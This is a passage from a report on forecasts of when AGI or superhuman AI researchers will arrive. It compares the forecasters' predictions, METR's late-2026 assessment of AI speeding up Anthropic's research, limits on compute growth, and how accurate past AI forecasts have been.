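| Patel | Nov 2026 | Best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, with no slowdown | Over 50%, with no slowdown |
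| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 within a year, with no slowdown | At least 1 in 3, with no slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Just under 50% in 2027 | Not stated |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | Better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 | At least 20% |

### Why the groups disagree

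Differences in definition explain some of the spread in this table. Altman's automated researcher, for example, could exist years before a machine that does every job. But the widest disagreement, between Kokotajlo and the expert panel, is larger than the dates suggest. Kokotajlo's milestone requires AI to surpass any human expert, while the panel's requires it to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of tasks, which should come earlier. Yet Kokotajlo gives the harder milestone more than a 50% chance before 2029, and the panel gives the easier one about 20% by 2039. The panel's conditions on price, sale and agreement might add several years, but they are unlikely to add decades unless the system stayed very expensive or governments kept it off the market.

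The timing of the surveys does not fully explain the gap between the forecasts either. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts was already 2030, about two decades earlier than the panel's.

Forecasts differ greatly depending on who makes them, even when the question is the same. 80,000 Hours compares groups that used the Metaculus test. In 2022, 33 superforecasters without special knowledge of AI gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had followed AI far more closely, gave a 25% chance by around 2029. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts accounts for part of the difference. The rest could be because knowledge of AI leads people to predict earlier dates, or because people who already expect AGI soon choose to study AI. The comparison cannot separate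 these explanations, and the same problem applies to Metaculus, whose contributors seem unusually interested in AI.

The individual forecasters are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. In his essay, Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with large parts of the research and writing. Patel also interviewed Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil within the same month. The November revisions by the AI Futures Project and Patel both relied on METR's report, so a company that treats them as separate evidence for an early date is partly counting that report twice.

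That report also shows how much assessments of AI progress depend on access to internal data. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. Including the internal models rules out that reading, and progress appears to have sped up to about 1.9 times its former rate. Most of the expert panel and nearly all the academics surveyed had not seen the internal data. Outsiders cannot check the finding either, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors.

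Company leaders have an incentive to make optimistic forecasts because they raise money on the promise of more capable AI. Their forecasts still deserve weight because they know the next generation of models better than anyone, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found their recent predictions only a little too optimistic. METR is a nonprofit that sells no AI, but it depends on the cooperation of the companies it assesses, and Mother Jones notes that critics therefore doubt its ability to act as a check on Anthropic.

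Even with the same data and no stake in the answer, forecasters would still disagree about automated AI research. Erdil calls this his main difference with Kokotajlo and Christiano. If the supply of computer chips and real-world data stayed roughly fixed, better AI would still find more efficient ways to use them, which would in turn produce better AI. They disagree about how long this loop would run before it stops. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, the loop will be strong enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not.

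Karthik Tadepalli accepts more of the case for short timelines but still rejects its conclusion. Tadepalli first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explanation of them, then reconsidered in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). METR's report measures how far AI is automating AI research. People with late timelines mostly dispute the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that beats experts in medicine, management or law, where training data may be slow to collect. METR's evidence doesn't address that step, so anyone who doubted it in October has no reason to stop now.

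This also explains why rising test scores do not bring the two camps together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on a hard mathematics test. But a forecaster who considers benchmarks a poor guide to general ability can expect the same scores and a much later date. Epoch AI sees this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, and the company Mechanize.

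In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks deserve distrust because internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends predict. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. METR based its estimate on Anthropic, for which Naam had little comparable data, so the two findings may reflect different companies as well as different measures.

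## Why so many forecasts turn on the years to 2030

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about dates, but in both their forecasts the yearly odds of very advanced AI arriving peak by the early 2030s and then fall. Forecasters expect a peak because AI companies are increasing the resources they put into AI at a rate they cannot sustain for long, and because AI has begun to speed up the research that improves it.

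### Inputs that cannot grow this fast for long

The best-known version of the argument about inputs is Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2025. Developers have improved AI by rapidly increasing computing power, money and research staff. These inputs are growing much faster than the economy that supplies them, so their growth has to slow. Todd expected that to happen between about 2028 and 2032. By then, AI would either be able to sustain the growth by earning money and doing research itself, or it would start to improve more slowly.

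Epoch AI had reached a similar date in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), after examining the supply of electricity, chips and training data, and the delays in passing data between chips. It concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits.

The clearest reason the growth has to end is financial. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If these companies together earned $100 billion a year and quadrupled that every year, after four years they would be earning about $26 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the world's present output. Customers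 would only pay that much if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work. Without such AI, revenue growth must fall well before then, and growth in computing power must fall with it, because revenue pays for the chips.

A toy case shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each of the four years to the end of 2030, if it hasn't arrived already, and a 3% chance in each year after that. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is still 34%, but the chance by the end of 2040 is

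1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 52%

Two-thirds of the probability up to 2040 therefore falls in the first four of the fourteen years. But the median date is late 2039, so a forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully tell a journalist "about 2040" while thinking that 2027 is the most likely year.

The drop from 10% to 3% is consistent with Tom Davidson's method, described earlier, which counts every 1% increase in computing power as one more trial with the same chance of success. If computing power quadruples each year, a year contains about 139 trials. If growth then slows to 50% a year, a year contains about 41. An annual hazard of 10% at the faster rate therefore becomes almost exactly 3% at the slower one.

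Davidson's method assumes that computing power drives progress, but better algorithms also improve AI. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithms' share of progress at perhaps 60% or 80%. With a 70% share, the hazard would fall from 10% to about 7% if computing power stopped growing in 2030 and algorithms kept improving as before.

| After 2030 | Yearly hazard | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Median |
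|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 10% | 34% | 61% | 77% | 2033 |
| Only computing power stops growing | 7% | 34% | 55% | 69% | 2034 |
| Most progress depends on computing power, which slows | 3% | 34% | 44% | 52% | 2039 |

The middle row is probably too generous. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need chips, so a chip shortage would also slow algorithmic progress after some delay. Better algorithms make the fall after 2030 shallower and harder to date, but they don't remove it.

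Forecasters have also predicted limits that did not appear on time. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, attributed much of the recent pace of progress to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Companies can make that shift only once, so the article predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, progress was still accelerating in October 2026.

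### How METR measures the length of a task

The feedback argument depends on how much research AI can do, and forecasters have mostly tracked this with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it. METR has professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the AI system six tries at each task, then fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time. In its usual form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of t hours as

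1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and b at 1, the system succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often misread as the time a system can work alone. AI is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and a system's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed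 at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, as a new employee would be. Someone who already knew the project would often finish faster, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

Forecasters choose a task length at which AI could do much of a researcher's job, then extend the horizon trend until it reaches that length. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the point at which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. With the horizon doubling every 170 days, that point was four years away. The article also projected that growth in computing power would start to slow around then, so on this forecast AI would begin to take over research just as the other sources of progress ran short.

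*METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached three hours in May 2026. From there, the horizon would reach one month (167 working hours) in early 2029 if it doubled every 170 days, or in early 2028 if it grew tenfold a year.

That extrapolation has a weak starting point, because METR's tasks have become too easy. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its newly enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures to show where the fitted curve should bend. Understanding AI cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At tenfold growth a year, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than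 a year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR tried to measure the feedback more directly by asking whether a leading company was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts in thezvi, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and code output, and about 15 interviews.

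The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing the other evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

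METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, which is some evidence against tying progress too closely to computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and had made few fully autonomous contributions.

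Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight because people had answered with little thought, and because making an engineer 12 times as fast does not speed up the whole company by as much.

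METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or new ideas that might stop progress within the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR lists several reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German translation. One is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than in those years, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold. METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

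Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from settling such questions themselves. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought the risk of helping competitors mattered more. He shared many of METR's conclusions, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

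Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, so it had a reason to want its AI development to look fast. But METR compared the public and private versions of the company's earlier risk report, from August, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

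### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues first worked out how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase, 80%, is about 0.7, which agrees with their estimate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That speedup is about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

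The Project's own model had not predicted this figure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the model, which simulates when AI will pass a series of milestones and how each one changes the speed of later research. An early milestone is the full automation of coding, called "Automated Coder". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

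By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer relied on METR's time horizon alone to date that milestone. Nobody knew what horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. The forecasters also used the leading AI company's revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. A simplified version of the coding method starts with Kokotajlo's estimates that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction, it would take 15 months.

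Even the most aggressive version of the full model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded with several simpler calculations, each extending a recent trend until AI reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
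| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps rising in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff speed-up | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per capability point | Each extra point on the capability index speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
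| Davidson's toy model | Better software is enough to sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives two dates because one version allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. The date based on the speed-up per capability point depends on the starting point. It is December if the staff surveys are accurate, and July if almost all of the speed-up from AI happened in the past 12 months.

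The automation method uses figures that Anthropic published in September. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributes in some way to more than 90%. Extrapolating from 26% to 100% assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. Companies usually hand over the easiest tasks first, so the method's estimate of late 2027 may be too early. On the other hand, the method leaves out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

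For the filtered model, the forecasters left all their earlier assumptions unchanged, ran many simulated futures and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

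The February 2027 date deserves less weight than the model's complexity might suggest. It comes from a small, unusual group of simulations, and the model had assigned a very low probability to what METR reported. Either something unlikely happened or some of the model's assumptions are wrong, and any wrong assumptions also affect the simulations that produced the date. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but could not reach a strong conclusion.

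They then combined the results with their own judgement to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also give chances between 35% and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because most of the methods draw on data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's estimate. An error in that estimate would shift those several results together.

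The dates are also very sensitive to the growth rate. If AI raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times normal in May and 1.7 times in November, the gain above normal is doubling about every three months. If that continued for another year, progress would reach nearly ten times the normal pace. If the May figure was really 1.4, the gain is doubling about every seven months, and the pace in November 2027 would be only about three times normal. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen.

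### Tidy tasks, scarce chips and a possible pause

The fact that METR studied only one company matters little for predicting when the first AGI will arrive, because only one developer has to build it and the fastest is the right one to watch. The narrow sample is a stronger objection to the evidence itself, since the internal OpenAI data that Ramez Naam examined pointed to slower progress.

A more serious difficulty is that METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but deciding which of a hundred methods should get scarce chips takes judgement. McCandlish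 summarised METR's conclusions as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If judgement improves more slowly than benchmark scores, the index could keep rising at twice its old rate while a Superhuman AI Researcher remained several years away.

The need to run experiments might also slow progress. In a personal view that some colleagues dispute, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that engineers who write eight times as much code are not doing eight times as much research, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Similarly, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

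A simple formula gives a similar result. Suppose 30% of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, and 70% comes from algorithms. Suppose also that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour when the number of chips is fixed. If AI multiplies research labour by L, the overall pace becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × √L

With an L of 1.6, AI makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The speedup of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues estimate requires an L of 4. A threefold speedup requires an L of about 15, and a tenfold speedup about 190.

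METR measured an acceleration in overall progress, which already includes any delay from experiments, so experiments can't explain it away. They could still make each further increase much harder. The formula underestimates future progress if AI learns to get more out of each experiment, and overestimates it if some experiments take months to run. The AI Futures Project allows for some of this. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, gives a 25% chance that hidden delays would stretch the step from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to at least six months.

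Governments or companies might also deliberately slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay of 12 September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them has to factor in the chance of a slowdown. If that chance is 30%, and a slowdown would rule out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, the Project's 35–65% falls to roughly 25–45%. A pause of a year or two would move much of the lost probability into 2028, 2029 and 2030, which a plan running to the end of the decade would still cover.

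## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Forecasts of AGI have almost no track record. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so only forecasts whose dates have passed can be checked, and all of those were wrong. Forecasts of nearer milestones, such as a test score or a company's year-end revenue, can be checked sooner and have a much fuller record.

### Forecasts of AGI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predicted dates in *How We're Predicting AI*, the best-known review of old AGI forecasts. They reported that experts contradicted one another and that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

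Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the spreadsheet behind their paper had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a date. They counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as experts and the other 33 as non-experts. But that label covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that their finding rests on this error.

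Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Among people working on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away and 8% more than 75 years away. Among other AI researchers the figures were 27% and 23%, and among people who were neither researchers nor futurists, 13% and 50%. The data are sparse, but they suggest that people who chose to work on AGI expected it soonest.

The tendency to predict AGI in about 20 years remains after the correction, and Sarma and colleagues call it "moving horizon" bias. It is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the two main expert surveys. The expert panel's median of 2050 was 24 years away when members gave it, and the AI Impacts survey's 2042 was about 17 years away. Other forecasts now fall outside that range. The Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

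A forecast can also have good premises and a poor date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated how much computing power AGI would need, using the human brain as one guide, and when developers would have it. The median date was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the Astral Codex Ten blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that computing power would drive progress, but considers the date about 20 years too late. Sarma and colleagues note that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and that newer figures give central dates around 2030. These assessments still compare an old forecast with newer ones.

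In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written well before METR's report on Anthropic, defined the prediction precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Forecasts of nearer milestones

Expert forecasts have sometimes been about right rather than too cautious. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Several years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall.

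Forecasters then began to underestimate progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the median forecast for mid-2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. In July 2022 Eli Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog to which Cotra contributes, progress in language models surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

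*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
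| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
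| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| A problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone, including Todd, who had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted the progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

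Todd blames much of the error on uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also assumed that test scores rise in a straight line. They tend to follow a curve on which the same progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would later raise it from 10% to 20%, rather than to the 12% a straight line would predict.

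This explanation also makes the seven misses in the table much weaker evidence than seven independent failures would be, because a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace of AI would get most of these questions wrong at once. The results fit Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But Todd also reports a likely miss in the other direction, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

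Some forecasters did well over the same period. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Respondents expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the top score was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. But most of the expert panel expected less than Todd's 32% on FrontierMath even a year later. The choice of forecasters can therefore matter more than the difficulty of the question.

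The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any measured model was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That was already within the range of the year-end medians.

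The panel's longer forecast may prove no more accurate. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 170 days from the May result, it would reach eight hours at the end of December 2026.

People are also too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

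### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published enough forecasts to show how one group's views have changed over time. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had an unusually good early record. In 2021 he wrote an imagined history of the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader in 2025 could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled account of real events.

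The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The April 2026 dates are approximate, because the group reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Published with *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and a new model |
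| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The later dates forecast in 2025 reflected a real change of view. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR's November 2026 estimate, which was very unlikely under the new model, was evidence against that assumption.

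In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, partly because of new data and partly on judgement. They shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because of METR's latest measurements. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task that would signal full automation of coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

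In a small August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April. *AI 2027* was most wrong about people and institutions. The forecasters had expected AI to become a much bigger public concern, and China's government to merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026. The August forecasts assumed for the first time that nobody would deliberately slow development, so they are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

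The largest change came in November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had estimated a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

Newspapers made some of these changes look larger than they were. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a later date from the new model. Several had also credited Kokotajlo with a date that the project's website calculated from Lifland's assumptions. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 gives a delay of about eight years, while Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

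The project's history contains a similar mismatch. It lists Kokotajlo's November 2020 median for AGI as 2030, but his statement at the time was about a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

Even with the errors removed, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by more than two years over nine months, then returned within the next ten months. A company that based its strategy on his median would have treated AGI as less urgent in January, then rushed to prepare for it in November.

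### Incentives and shared circles

Forecast dates depend on how the question is worded, as the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations showed. Sarma and colleagues estimate that phrasing the same definition differently can shift a forecast by 10 to 15 years.

Financial interests can distort market forecasts as well as those of company leaders. Sarma and colleagues warn that traders with a stake in AI may try to move prediction markets to influence the narrative about timelines. Few people trade on questions about the distant future, so a wealthy trader could move those prices fairly cheaply.

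Forecasters also influence one another. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because people drawn to AI safety tend to hold them. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035, he thinks at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Learning from well-informed people is sensible, but it makes agreement within the group weaker evidence for outsiders. Such influence may also make opinion shift suddenly. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that many people who changed their dates after METR's report were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

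### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives, an effect known as reflexivity. If investors believe that AGI is close, they pay for more chips and researchers, which may bring it closer. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He does not measure how much the warnings affected funding.

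Investment is harder to use as evidence for AI forecasts because the forecasts themselves influence investment. Sarma and colleagues note that large technology firms were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. Spending on that scale suggests conviction, but the firms that spend most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and a firm may invest only because it fears falling behind a rival. When companies buy AI because a consultant has told them to prepare for 2030, their spending helps pay for the next models.

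A forecast can also turn out wrong because people act on it. The AI Futures Project wants governments to respond to its 2027 date by pausing development. If they did, perhaps because they believed the forecast, AGI would arrive later and the forecast would look wrong. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so a pause would not contradict it, but nobody could then score it.

### Strong and weak signals

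Sarma and colleagues put the most trust in three kinds of evidence: growth in computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware; the decisions of investors, who lose money if they are wrong; and scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to a model's error rate and have held over a very wide range. All three are better at showing that AI will keep improving than at showing how much improvement AGI requires.

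Sarma and colleagues trust benchmarks much less. AI models often reach the top of a leading test within two years, questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for whichever tests people watch. Forecasting models like Cotra's have a different weakness, because modest changes to assumptions about the brain can move the predicted date by decades. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the general shift towards earlier dates as robust, but not any particular date. They describe the methods behind that shift as independent, which overstates their independence because many forecasters share data and have friends in common.

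### What a board can infer

A board has good reason to expect AI to reach a given test score sooner than the typical expert predicts, and to widen the range around any forecast date. Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts in the other direction, because what they said would happen in six months has tended to take six to 18 months. Applying this correction to Dario Amodei's January 2026 projection of six to 12 months for software engineering gives a range from mid-2026 to early 2029. The later date extends to three years a rule that Todd drew from only 18 months of experience.

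Boards can also get forecasts from AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. About a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and it probably still trails the best human forecasters on them. Companies mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen to their prices if a competitor automates first.

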